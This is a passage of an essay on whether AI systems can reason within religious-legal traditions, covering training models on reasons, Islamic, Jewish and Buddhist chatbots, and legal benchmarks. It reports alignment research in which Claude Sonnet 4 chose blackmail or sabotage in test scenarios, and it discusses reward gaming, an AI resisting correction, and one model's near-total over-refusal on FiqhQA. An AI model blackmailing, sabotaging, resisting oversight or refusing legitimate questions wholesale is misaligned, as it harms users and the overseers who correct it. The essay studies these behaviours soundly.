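He also has a stake in getting things right, because he lives by the monastic rules he is studying and may break one if he misunderstands it. His teachers have a stake too, since some of their students will teach the next generation.

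An apprentice may eventually gain the standing to change what others learn. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacIntyre thinks mastering a tradition includes "knowing how to go further" and directing others to do so. Sa skya Paṇḍita did this when he shortened his teacher's list of points of defeat. Sangpo's contribution is more modest. He began studying biology, neuroscience and physics in 2006 and now teaches science to other monastics. He also works with scientists on *tukdam*, a state in which advanced practitioners are said to keep meditating after clinical death while their bodies stay fresh. The team's methods include EEG and thermal imaging. A first-year student who suggested testing such a claim would probably have had less influence.

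Developers can correct a language model extensively. It is much less clear that a model can have a stake in the practice, or that anyone should give it the standing to revise the practice's standards. People who doubt that AI can take part in a practice usually focus on whether it can have a stake.

### The case that internal goods require a needy life

In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), MacIntyre treats human beings as animals that start life weak and untrained and are likely to become infirm later. In his account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a child becomes an independent reasoner by learning to redirect and transform her desires, and even as an adult she needs friends to tell her the truth about herself. The chess lesson fits this account well because the child already wanted something, and a person who wished the child well used that desire to lead the child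 to a better one.

There is a good argument that no current AI system can have internal goods. A good has to be good for someone whose life can go better or worse, and one of the internal goods of portrait painting is the life of a painter. A language model was never a child and will never be old or hungry, and it is hard to see how its life could go better because it found a good argument. MacIntyre also thinks every practice requires courage, which he defines as the capacity to risk harm to oneself. A jurist who issues an unpopular ruling may lose his post, but a model that produces the same ruling risks nothing comparable.

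Sangpo reaches a similar conclusion from Buddhism, though he says his knowledge of AI is very limited. He calls compassion "a way of being" and thinks the care people have received shapes how they treat others. He thinks an AI system with enough information might look compassionate, but that genuine compassion is almost impossible without felt experience. He also expects AI to smooth over distress where a compassionate person might do something unpleasant for someone's long-term benefit. This second claim is about behaviour and is weaker, because developers can train a model to give unwelcome advice.

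The argument from need is plausible for today's systems, but it isn't conclusive. MacIntyre was explaining how human beings come to have internal goods, and it takes a further argument to show that nothing could have them in another way. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, a post about the document describing how the company wants its Claude models to behave, expresses uncertainty about whether Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show whether a system's legal reasoning is any good.

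### The case that performance is enough

A designer who wants to represent a tradition may not need a system that belongs to it. Students learn from law books, which have no internal goods. Players who enjoy chess could improve by studying AlphaZero's games, although AlphaZero presumably never enjoyed playing them. MacIntyre allows that a great violinist may be vicious and a great chess player mean-spirited. Such people rely on the virtues of others to keep the practice going, and a machine could do the same, provided that the people around it still care enough to catch its mistakes.

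Zen might seem a hard case for this view, because its teachers aim at an insight they think words can't convey. In *Can AI Facilitate Genuine Nondualist Understanding?*, Krägeloh and Berryman (2026) present a simulated dialogue in which a Zen master questions an AI. The AI tells him that there is speech but no speaker. When he asks for its true nature in one word, it stays silent, and he remarks that this is better than most monks. Krägeloh and Berryman find such performances remarkably sophisticated, but suspect that they may be only "simulated understanding". They also worry that easy answers could spare students the struggle that contemplative traditions consider essential. Sangpo illustrates a similar worry with a man whose muscles waste away because he sends a robot to the gym to lift weights in his place.

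The master's praise is poor evidence of insight, since he is a character in the dialogue. But the exchange might be quite useful to someone who only wants to know how Zen masters question their students. So the case for performance is convincing when the goal is to represent a tradition rather than to join it or replace its training.

A competent system has to perform well on new cases and when nobody is checking. Whether it does depends on what it learned to act on, which is the main argument for trying to teach it the tradition's reasons.

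### Training on reasons

Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, consists mostly of explanation. It acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules also fail to cover every situation, so Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgement, and tries to explain the rules it keeps. In most cases, Anthropic wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to construct the rules itself.

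Askell and colleagues think that a few well-understood rules, combined with good judgement, tend to generalise better than unexplained constraints. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics. If Claude had to follow this rule even when doing so didn't serve the person, it might learn more generally that it cares more about covering itself than about helping.

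OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision explains existing principles more clearly, removes much of the detailed guidance on style, and organises the rest around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, adds that current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, and that OpenAI is exploring training methods to help them internalise it.

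Some experiments support this approach. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

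This suggests an experiment with the Hanukkah lights. One copy of a model could learn from documents that explain Hillel's count by the days of the festival, and another from documents that explain it by the principle of increase. If the method works for law, the two copies should disagree about the household with oil for two lights. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents have to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning both in the same text is not enough.

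Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. They expanded five safety rules into two versions of equal length, one with explanations and one with many subrules. Both additions made the models behave better in unfamiliar situations. The table shows how often models reinterpreted the rules to justify doing harm.

| Training documents | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
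| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports a related effect in Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail or sabotage, it did so 22 per cent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent. Adding reasoning about the assistant's values to the examples reduced it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. Claude had rewritten each answer in that set to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent.

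The evidence favours teaching reasons along with rules and examples, but it has limits. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which was testing its own approach, and the scenarios involve blackmail and sabotage, not disputed points of law. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so the models may have learned to state Claude's views without holding them. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards if its training encouraged that, just as a child who has been told why cheating spoils chess may still cheat if it earns him candy.

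Training on reasons can produce a system that applies a reason to new cases instead of only copying past rulings. This ability doesn't show that the system cares about the reason or that it should have a say in revising it. Anthropic asked earlier Claude models for comments on the constitution and expects to keep revising the document, but the company makes the final decision.

Anthropic also says it wants Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent". *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reads this as an embrace of virtue ethics and, as its title suggests, considers the aim dangerous. One danger is that a system confident in its own virtue might resist correction. Anthropic tries to prevent this in the constitution by ranking human oversight above Claude's ethical judgement for now, because training may have left Claude with flawed values that it can't detect. An apprentice defers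 to his master for a similar reason, but he can expect to outgrow the need to do so.

### Building an apprenticeship

Practitioners should correct a system's individual moves as well as its final answers. Suppose a system tells that household to light both lamps, citing the principle of increase. A reviewer who agreed with the conclusion might give it full marks, but a rabbi checking each step would notice that the system treated one explanation of Hillel's count as settled and left out the other. She should rewrite that step and explain the change, since a low score alone wouldn't identify the mistake. In the Pramana experiment, by contrast, the models learned from finished arguments, with no opponent to object.

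The cases should also get gradually harder. Mowshowitz, reviewing the revised Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A designer could begin with settled rulings, then add cases where rival reasons lead to the same answer, cases where they lead to different answers, and finally cases on which respected authorities still disagree. It isn't clear that the order affects a model's learning as it does a monk's. Even so, practitioners can find out where the system's competence ends by keeping back some cases from each level for testing.

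That gives the practitioners a basis for deciding when the system must defer. They might require it to hand over any question that depends on facts about a particular household, or any case where the reasons conflict and no authority has ruled. It could still set out the arguments and tell the user whom to ask. If it produces an argument for changing a standard, it should send the argument to the practitioners as a proposal and keep applying the existing standard until they decide. They can change these limits one topic at a time, as a monastery examines its students subject by subject.

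## What religious-legal chatbots reproduce

During Ramadan 2025, Saudi Arabia's Presidency of Religious Affairs introduced a robot that answers visitors' religious questions at the Grand Mosque in Mecca. According to Gulf News' *Ramadan 2025* (2025), the robot answers from an "integrated, governed database", and visitors can speak to a senior cleric by video if the database has no answer to their question. Saudi Gazette's *New AI-powered robot enhances pilgrim experience at Grand Mosque in Makkah* (2025) reports that the presidency launched a second version that May and kept the video calls.

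Other chatbots write a new answer to each question. Fanar-Sadiq, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, looks up religious sources and then has a language model reason over them. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT has no special religious library and relies mostly on its training, though it may search the web.

| System | Rulings | Reasons | New judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Mosque robot | Yes, from the database | Only if someone stored them with the ruling | None; a cleric makes them by video |
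| Fanar-Sadiq | Yes, from documents and calculators | Yes, with citations | It can write them, but its makers don't offer them as binding |
| ChatGPT-5 | It reports other people's | Yes | It produced new arguments but declined to rule |

Stored answers are the safest of the three, but they can still be wrong for the person asking. Muslims may shorten some prayers while travelling. Suppose a pilgrim staying in Mecca for ten days asks the robot whether he may do this, and it gives the general answer that travellers may. Ḥanafīs would agree, because they count him as a traveller unless he plans to stay at least fifteen days. Shāfiʿīs set the limit at about four days, so they would tell him to pray in full. Because the robot had a stored answer, it would not offer him a cleric. A better rule would also refer questions to a cleric when a missing fact could change the ruling.

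### From question to answer in Fanar-Sadiq

People have used Fanar-Sadiq about 1.9 million times in less than a year. Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026), in *Fanar-Sadiq*, describe how it handles a question in Arabic or English:

1. A classifier decides whether the question concerns Islam. If it doesn't, a general assistant answers.
2. A language model assigns the question to one of nine types, such as a request for a ruling, a verse or a prayer time. If the model's confidence is low, the program compares the question with stored examples of each type.
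3. Ordinary code calculates inheritance shares, alms, calendar dates and prayer times. Requests for a verse go to a database that returns the exact text.
4. For a ruling, a search program picks out 12 documents by default. They come from a collection of more than 50,000 that includes the Qur'an, hadith, classical law books and modern fatwas, which are scholars' answers to legal questions. (Elsewhere in the paper, the figure is over 500,000.)
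5. A language model writes the answer from those documents. Its instructions are to state the ruling's scope, separate the ruling from the evidence, cite sources and acknowledge uncertainty when they conflict. It must also rank the Qur'an first, then sound hadith, scholarly consensus and analogy.

The second step assigned 90.1 per cent of 705 real questions to the right type. A mistake here can be serious, because an inheritance question that goes to the language model in step 5 never reaches the calculator.

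To check the inheritance calculator, Abbas and colleagues collected 887 cases from fatwas on the website IslamWeb and used GPT-5 to compare the calculator's division of each estate with the scholar's. GPT-5 found a match in 802 of 883 cases (90.83 per cent) in the first run and 747 of 884 (84.50 per cent) in a second, which used a different method of extracting and judging the cases. The researchers describe no change to the calculator between runs, so the six-point gap probably reflects how hard it is to read fatwas automatically. Only 35 cases in the first run were outright mismatches, and the other unmatched cases were partial matches or unclear. Someone who knows inheritance law would have to read those 35 to find out whether the calculator, the extraction or the fatwa was wrong.

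When the schools disagree about an inheritance, for example over whether a widow shares in a surplus, the inheritance calculator shows each school's result. The alms calculator shows only one result. Muslims owe 2.5 per cent a year on savings above a threshold, which jurists have set by the value of either gold or silver. The calculator uses whichever is worth less, 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver. If gold costs 70 times as much as silver by weight, the gold threshold is ten times the silver one. The calculator would then tell a woman whose savings fall between the two that she owes alms, although she owes nothing by the gold threshold. Abbas and colleagues follow the view that the lower threshold does more for the poor. That is a good argument, but the user should see both results, as she would for an inheritance.

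### Whether a ranking is a method

The instruction to rank sources looks like a simplified version of the method of Islamic law, but jurists can follow the ranking perfectly and still disagree, because it doesn't determine which operative reason to use in an analogy. Suppose someone asks whether he may trade one pound of iron for two on the spot. The Qur'an, the hadith on the six commodities and scholarly consensus don't cover iron. That leaves analogy, by which Ḥanafīs forbid the trade and Shāfiʿīs allow it. In Fanar-Sadiq, the answer could depend on which school's jurists wrote most of the 12 documents.

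The ranking also favors some schools over others. Mālikīs have traditionally let the established practice of Medina outweigh some hadiths, and Ẓāhirīs reject analogy altogether. A system that applied one ranking to every question would misrepresent both schools.

It is also hard to tell whether the model uses the ranking at all. Some retrieved documents are fatwas, in which a scholar has already reached a conclusion. The model could copy that conclusion and then list the evidence in the approved order. Its citations wouldn't reveal this, because the program checks only which document a citation refers to, and that document may not support the claim. A designer could remove every fatwa on the question and see whether the model still reaches a defensible ruling from the law books.

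The documents and tools clearly help with conclusions. On FatwaQA, a set of 2,000 questions about Islamic law and finance, the system's language model, Fanar, gave the reference answer 44.5 per cent of the time on its own, and the full system did so 65.1 per cent of the time. But this compares whole systems, so it can't isolate what the ranking contributed. The ranking is closer to one of Polanyi's maxims than to a school's method, because a beginner in a law school could memorise it in a minute but would need years of teaching to learn how to use it.

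### ChatGPT as a study partner

In *The Robot Rabbi*, a blogger's field report, Brand told ChatGPT-5 that he was an observant Jew and asked it to be his rabbi. It declined to issue *psak*, a binding ruling. When he promised to supply every relevant fact, it replied, "I can't give psak—even with full details," and explained that a ruling needs a human rabbi who knows the person and can take responsibility.

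It offered instead to act as a *chevrusa*, or study partner. It would gather sources, set out the main opinions and their practical differences, and draft a page for Brand to take to his rabbi. It also listed the facts the rabbi would want, including local custom, health and financial pressure. That list is valuable because a person with a question often doesn't know which facts matter.

When asked to justify its refusal to give a ruling, ChatGPT-5 cited Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist and philosopher, who held that only someone who has reached the necessary level may give legal rulings. The same passage also condemns a scholar who has reached that level and refuses to rule. Declining is therefore right only if the system is unqualified, and the tradition's members would have to decide what qualifies it.

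Brand found that ChatGPT-5 offered legal reasoning much more freely than rulings. He gave it a question from the Israeli rabbinate's examinations about salting meat, which draws out the blood. One source forbids using a vessel without holes after salting meat in it, while according to another, salting doesn't affect vessels. ChatGPT-5 reconciled them by distinguishing dry salting from salting in which blood and juices collect at the bottom and soak into the vessel. This is a proper legal move, like the Tibetan reply about the colour of clouds. However, Brand deliberately didn't check the answers for errors, and the distinction may have come from a commentary in the model's training data.

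He then asked for a new insight about the metaverse (shared virtual spaces). ChatGPT-5 argued that a "place" in Jewish law can depend on people's shared understanding of a boundary, so someone could have a regular place of prayer in a virtual synagogue. It gave most of its detailed sources only when asked. The Talmud praises people who pray in a fixed place, but that doesn't establish that a place can exist without walls or ground. A study partner should challenge that step, but here the user would have to.

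Users can't count on a chatbot to refuse to rule. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Jan, 2026) compares scholars' fatwas on yoga with fatwas that GPT-4o, an older model, produced on the same subject. With different wording or a different model, a chatbot may act as a mufti, a scholar who issues fatwas, rather than as a study partner.

### A Buddhist chatbot and its guardians

NORBU, a Buddhist chatbot from Malaysia, draws on more than 3,000 sources, including the whole Pali canon, the scriptures of the Theravada school. Its creator, Lim Kooi Fong, says in Handful of Leaves' *How reliable is Norbu the Chatbot?* (2025) that it runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though Lai, in *AI Ethics and the Humanities*, describes it as built on ChatGPT. Monastics and lay experts called "Source Guardians" look after the sources and correct the answers.

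Lim hopes that NORBU will let people question the Buddha's teachings, in the spirit of the debates at Nālandā, the monastic university of ancient India. The guardians' work may work against this goal. If a user's questions lead NORBU to contradict itself, the guardians try to tune NORBU to remove the contradiction, whereas in Tibetan courtyard debate the purpose of the questioning is to find one. Lim's team is also adding Chinese and Tibetan sources to the Theravada ones, and these traditions disagree on important points. Before removing a contradiction, the guardians should find out whether NORBU made a mistake or combined teachings from two schools that conflict.

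NORBU's users can also mark an answer as "Helpful", which Lim treats as confirming that it was accurate. But someone who has to ask what a teaching means is in a poor position to confirm the answer. By contrast, according to Lai, monks will monitor BuddhaBot Plus, a joint project of Kyoto University and Bhutan's Central Monastic Body, and the system must pass a safety assessment before the public can use it.

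Lim tells users to take ethical dilemmas, advanced meditation and personal crises to a human teacher. Some of his reasons concern skill, such as a teacher's ability to watch a student practise, but others would apply even if NORBU's advice were perfect. In many Buddhist traditions, a student receives a teaching or an initiation directly from a teacher who received it the same way, and a chatbot is not part of that lineage.

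### Wrong answers and unqualified answerers

Religious authorities object to AI rulings on two grounds, which they often combine. They argue that the answers are wrong, and that an AI has no standing to give them even when they are right.

Nahdlatul Ulama, a very large Muslim organisation in Indonesia, relied on the first objection. In September 2023, its scholars decided that people may ask AI about religion but may not treat the answers as guidance to act on, the news agency ANTARA reported from the press conference. ANTARA's *AI dan pentingnya generasi digital non radikalis* explains that the correctness of AI is not yet guaranteed. This objection could weaken as systems improve, but it was still well supported in early 2026. In *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), the best of nine models got about two-thirds of the answers right.

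Ma'ruf Amin, a senior cleric who was then Indonesia's vice president, made the second objection. VOI's *Vice President* (2024) quotes him as calling AI "just a tool" and insisting that a fatwa must come from a person with the authority to issue one, a requirement that a more accurate AI would still not meet.

In April 2024, the American organisation Catholic Answers released a chatbot in the character of a priest, "Father Justin". After complaints, it quickly dropped the title and made the character a layman. The change didn't make the chatbot's answers more accurate, but it withdrew the claim to an office the chatbot didn't hold. In Catholic teaching, only a priest can absolve a penitent, so a chatbot couldn't do so even if it recited the words of absolution perfectly.

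*Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, a ruling from Egypt's state fatwa authority, Dar Al-Ifta, forbids people to rely on AI for a fatwa. It says that the answers may be wrong or contradictory and that the applications follow no sound method. It also requires a mufti to be, among other things, a legally accountable Muslim who is honest and upright, and says that nobody should rely on a person who lacks these qualities, however learned.

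The ruling cites the maxim that a ruling stands or falls with its effective cause, meaning the operative reason for it. If the reason for this ban is that chatbots make errors, the ban should lapse once a chatbot is accurate enough. The ruling's closing paragraph leaves room for this reading, since it says that no *current* application matches a qualified scholar's flexibility.

Two cases involving human scholars seem to support the explanation based on standing. A qualified mufti sometimes makes mistakes and may still issue fatwas, while a dishonest scholar may not, even if his answer happens to be correct. But reliability could explain both cases, because qualified people are usually right and a questioner can check someone's reputation more easily than his reasoning. The required qualities would then serve as a practical test for accuracy, much as intoxication is a practical test for harm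 to the mind. The requirement that a mufti be a Muslim is harder to explain this way. I expect jurists would disagree about which reason governs, and the published ruling doesn't settle it.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, part of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, permits AI under six conditions, including a lawful purpose and transparency, but its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doesn't mention fatwas. The Academy's secretary general, Koutoub Moustapha Sano, discussed them in a speech a month later. According to the Academy's summary, *Secretary General Emphasizes Importance of Harnessing AI in Contemporary Fatwa Issuance* (2025), he said that AI cannot properly weigh conflicting evidence, and compared issuing fatwas without qualifications to practising medicine without a licence. This comparison can support an objection about either skill or accountability.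 A medical licence is evidence of skill, which a chatbot might one day demonstrate in an examination, but it also makes a doctor answerable for what she does.

In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, 'Ayyad, gives most weight to the argument that AI bears none of a mufti's religious responsibility. He also argues that AI responds to the words of a question, while a scholar has to understand the person asking. Someone who asks whether his divorce has taken effect may need a mediator before he needs a ruling. The argument about understanding the person is partly about accuracy, and a system that asked good follow-up questions would partly address it. Responsibility can affect accuracy too, since a mufti who expects to answer to God for a mistake has a strong reason to check his work.

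None of this rules out using AI for research. In *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, an article on the website of Jordan's fatwa department, al-Sharif (2026) allows a mufti to use AI to collect opinions and index evidence. The mufti must review everything, take responsibility for the ruling, and tell the questioner that AI was only a tool. Abbas and colleagues accept a similar limit, stating that Fanar-Sadiq doesn't issue binding fatwas. But a disclaimer may not achieve much. 'Ayyad points out that a person who reads that his marriage is invalid may act on it immediately.

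The standing of a system's makers also matters. CSIS's *Chat GPMufti* reports that the United Arab Emirates dropped its Virtual Ifta service within two years as the government turned to business uses of AI. Some critics had questioned why a government had created a religious chatbot at all, according to CSIS's *Cyber Sheikh*. A designer can respect such concerns by having the system attribute each ruling to the scholar or school that gave it, so that the user can decide whether to accept that authority.

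### Six questions to try on any system

A reader can learn a good deal about a religious chatbot in half an hour, using a topic she knows well:

1. **Ask for a familiar ruling and open the source.** Does the source support it, and for this kind of case?
2. **Ask for the reason, then change the fact it depends on.** If a drink is forbidden because it intoxicates, what about the same drink without alcohol? A system that only matches words may repeat the ban.
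3. **Ask about something the schools dispute.** One pound of iron for two will do. Does the answer name the schools, or give one school's view as the law?
4. **Leave out a fact that matters.** Does the system ask how long the traveller is staying?
5. **Ask about something too new for anyone to have ruled on.** Does it hand the question over, label its answer as a suggestion, or present a guess as settled law?
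6. **Find out who stands behind the answers.** Look for the names of the scholars who approved them, and for a way to report a mistake to someone who can correct it.

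## Testing for standards of argument and not only conclusions

A user can catch a chatbot's plain mistakes in half an hour of questioning, but it is much harder to tell whether a correct answer came from reasoning by the tradition's standards or from recalling a similar answer in the training text. To find out, a tester needs cases in which reasoning and recall lead to different answers. Existing tests contain few such cases.

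### IslamicLegalBench

Elmahjub and colleagues built IslamicLegalBench from 38 books written between the eighth and twentieth centuries. The books come from seven schools: the four main Sunni ones, the Ẓāhirīs, and the Twelver and Zaydī branches of Shīʿī Islam. A specialist in Islamic law read them and wrote 271 questions with reference answers, which the team expanded into 718 items of 13 kinds. Without any books to consult, nine models answered every item twice, once from the question alone and once after seeing a few solved examples.

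Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked the answers against the reference answers. To check its marking, two experts in Islamic law separately marked 140 answers to the harder questions without seeing o3's marks. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, the two experts scored 0.73 with each other, and o3 scored 0.78 with one of them and 0.84 with the other. This is good evidence that o3 applied the marking guide as a person would, but it doesn't show that the reference answers were right.

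The table groups the items by task and gives the best score any model reached for each group in either round. The last column shows whether each kind of item tests a model's ability to return a ruling, give the reasons for it, or reach a new judgement.

| What the item asks for | Items | Best score | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| School, author or century of a book | 146 | 88–92% | None |
| Whether a book covers a topic | 267 | 98.5% | None |
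| Which other jurists a book cites on a point | 83 | 47.0% | Rulings, and who held them |
| An article or maxim from a legal code | 13 | 61.5% | Rulings |
| Exact conditions for a legal act | 34 | 55.9% | Rulings |
| Difference between two similar rules | 21 | 57.1% | Rulings |
| Summary of what a code lays down | 57 | 59.6% | Rulings |
| Operative reason for a ruling | 63 | 82.5% | Reasons |
| Maxim behind a ruling | 17 | 88.2% | Reasons |
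| Comparison of schools | 5 | 80.0% | Reasons |
| Ruling on a new case | 12 | 83.3% | New judgements |

GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 67.65 per cent, but that figure weights the 13 kinds of item equally, so the five items comparing schools count as much as the 267 about which topics a book covers. GPT-5 answered about 77 per cent of all items correctly. The averaging also makes small differences unreliable. GPT-5's overall score rose 2.2 points when it was given solved examples, but two more correct answers among the five comparisons added 3.1 points on their own.

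The largest group of items, on whether a book covers a topic, is probably too easy. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, scored 97.8 per cent on it, ahead of GPT-5's 93.6. The topics seem to have come from the books themselves, so most of the correct answers are probably "yes", and a model could do well by always answering yes.

The researchers also included 51 questions with false premises. In one, the model has to explain what makes a certain book typical of Mālikī method, although the book is a major Ḥanafī work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 5.9 per cent of the false premises when given no examples. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the worst result, accepting 86.3 per cent when given examples. On average, examples raised acceptance slightly, from 37 to 41 per cent. But only six of the 51 premises misstate the law, such as one that raises the number of male witnesses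 a marriage needs from two to four. The other 45 concern who wrote a book, when, or for which school, so a model could correct all of them and still accept a bad legal argument.

### Why reasons scored higher than conditions

Without examples, GPT-5 scored 82.5 per cent on naming operative reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score on listing exact conditions, at 55.9 per cent. All nine models did better on reasons than on conditions, although the specialist who graded the tasks for difficulty had put reasons in the hardest group.

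Models may be better at legal reasoning than at recalling texts. A person can understand why the law restricts the sale of debts without being able to recite a manual. A designer who believed this of models could give the system the books and expect it to reason well from them.

Or models may score well by giving plausible generalities. Much of Islamic commercial law aims to prevent usury and excessive uncertainty, so an answer that mentions both will often be right, whatever the question. Elmahjub and colleagues lean towards this view, and think long, fluent answers let models appear competent without exact knowledge.

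A model may also have memorized the reasons. Jurists recorded the operative reasons for many rulings, and textbooks and websites repeat a well-known reason more often than one manual's full list of conditions. A model could then recall "because it intoxicates" in the same way it recalls "wine is forbidden".

Two answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the same Ḥanafī manual show why the scores can't settle this. When asked for Abū Ḥanīfa's conditions for a forward sale, in which the buyer pays now for goods that arrive later, the model listed six. It lost marks for two that were missing from the reference answer: that the goods be available, and that the contract name a place of delivery. When asked why people may not sell a debt for a debt, it gave four reasons and received full marks, although the reference answer had only two.

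At least one of the supposed inventions also seems to be real. The *Hidāya*, a standard twelfth-century Ḥanafī manual, attributes seven conditions to Abū Ḥanīfa, including a seventh that the place of delivery be named when the goods are costly to carry. The reference answer has only six. One specialist extracted all the answers, and the researchers thought a second reader was unnecessary at that stage because the answers came straight from the books, but a second reader might have caught this.

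Scores also depend on how many elements an answer must contain. If a model gets any single element right 90 per cent of the time, it would give a complete two-part reason 0.9² = 81 per cent of the time, but a complete list of six conditions only 0.9⁶ = 53 per cent of the time. These figures are close to the best scores on the two tasks. The real questions vary in length, so this is only an illustration, but the gap could appear even if models handled reasons and texts equally well.

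The researchers scored only final answers, because the reference answers contain no steps to compare against. The judge could read any reasoning a model wrote out, but only as context. A model that reached the right answer by a bad argument would therefore get full marks.

The twelve new cases come closest to testing a tradition's standards, but there are too few of them to show much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 10 of the 12 right without examples and 7 with them. By the Wilson method, 10 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate from about 55 to 95 per cent. The cases also may not be very new. The published example asks whether someone may sell a car that he plans to buy from a dealer next week, and the question names the principle to apply, the ban on selling what one doesn't have. In a well-known hadith, Ḥakīm ibn Ḥizām asks Muhammad whether he may sell people goods and buy them in the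 market later, and Muhammad tells him not to. Anyone who remembered that exchange could answer the question by replacing the goods with a car.

### What other tests measure

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduced FiqhQA, which tests whether models can give correct rulings and decline to answer when they can't. It has 120 questions, mostly about worship, with an answer for each of the four main Sunni schools in both English and Arabic. In part of the study, the researchers told the models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, and threatened them with jail for a mistake. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to answer 90 per cent of the Arabic questions, answered about 9 per cent correctly and got 1 per cent wrong. Under the same instructions, GPT-4o declined none of the English questions and got about 45 per cent wrong.

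Gemini's caution made it safe but nearly useless. A good jurist usually declines to answer for a specific reason, such as a missing fact. A better test would mix answerable questions with ones that the given facts can't settle, then check whether the model declines only the second kind. Another weakness of FiqhQA is that GPT-4o drafted the reference answers from an encyclopedia, took the test and marked it, although people reviewed the answers and checked a tenth of the marking.

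IslamicMMLU, from Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicMMLU*, has 10,013 multiple-choice questions on the Qur'an, hadith and law. Most of its legal questions measure whether a model can recognise a ruling. Gemini 3 Flash did best on these, with 89.1 per cent. Another 800 questions measure bias. In one, a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian. All four options are correct, one for each Sunni school, so a model's choices show which school it tends to follow. GPT-5.1 picked the Ḥanbalī answer 35.6 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash chose among the schools almost equally. (The paper treats GPT-5.1's preference as compatible with chance after correcting for the number of models tested. That can't be right for 800 questions, where 35.6 per cent is about seven standard errors above 25.)

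An even spread isn't obviously better than a preference. Someone who followed Gemini's choices would be Ḥanafī about marriage and Mālikī about fasting for no reason, and many jurists disapprove of mixing schools in that way. A competent adviser would ask which school the woman follows or tell her that the schools disagree. The test allows neither response, because models must answer with a single letter.

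Rabbinic ordination exams require candidates to give reasons. The blog post *LLM Semicha, Part I* tested three older models on a question from the Israeli rabbinate's exam about forbidden food that gets mixed with permitted food. A small amount usually loses its forbidden status in the larger mixture, but not if it will become permitted by itself, like an egg laid on a festival. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, explained this exception by saying that one can simply wait. Rabbi Nissim of Gerona, a fourteenth-century authority, said instead that the forbidden item doesn't differ from the permitted ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 3 points out of 10. It had the general idea but attributed to Rabbi Nissim an explanation that sounded like Rashi's. The other two models scored zero, and one cited a medieval commentary that the blogger says doesn't exist.

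One question graded by one marker isn't enough to establish how good these models were. But this way of marking would suit larger tests, because it gives credit for knowing who held which reason. Confusing the two reasons is a serious mistake in a tradition where they might lead to different answers in a later case.

*DharmaBench* (Golan Hashiloni, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers 13 classification and detection tasks for Buddhist texts, six in Sanskrit and seven in Tibetan. The tasks test whether a model can handle the texts, which it must do before it can give rulings or reasons. A model that did well on them might still lose a beginners' debate about the colour of a conch, because they don't directly measure any of the three targets.

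### Scores from newer models

Stronger models have replaced the leading ones in these studies and would probably do better on most of the questions, but general legal tests can't measure how much better. On Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a leaderboard for a large collection of legal tasks, Claude Fable 5 ranked first in October 2026 with 88.6 per cent, while GPT-5, released in 2025, had 86.0. More than a year of rapid progress added less than three points, so the test has little room left to distinguish between strong models.

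*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) is more informative because models had to reason from a stated outlook. The study used 110 United States Supreme Court cases in which one justice wrote the Court's opinion and another wrote a dissent. Each model first read a justice's earlier opinions and summarised the justice's legal philosophy on fourteen scales, such as whether to interpret a law by its text or its purpose. The model then received this profile, without the justice's name, and predicted how the justice would answer the main legal question in a new case.

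When the models received no profile, their answers matched the Court's ruling 91 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute this to recall, since the rulings are famous and public. With a profile, the models correctly predicted 83 per cent of the answers in the Court's opinions but only 41 per cent of those in the dissents. Across both, they predicted 62 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent without profiles. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with 71 per cent.

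| Condition | Court's opinions | Dissents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
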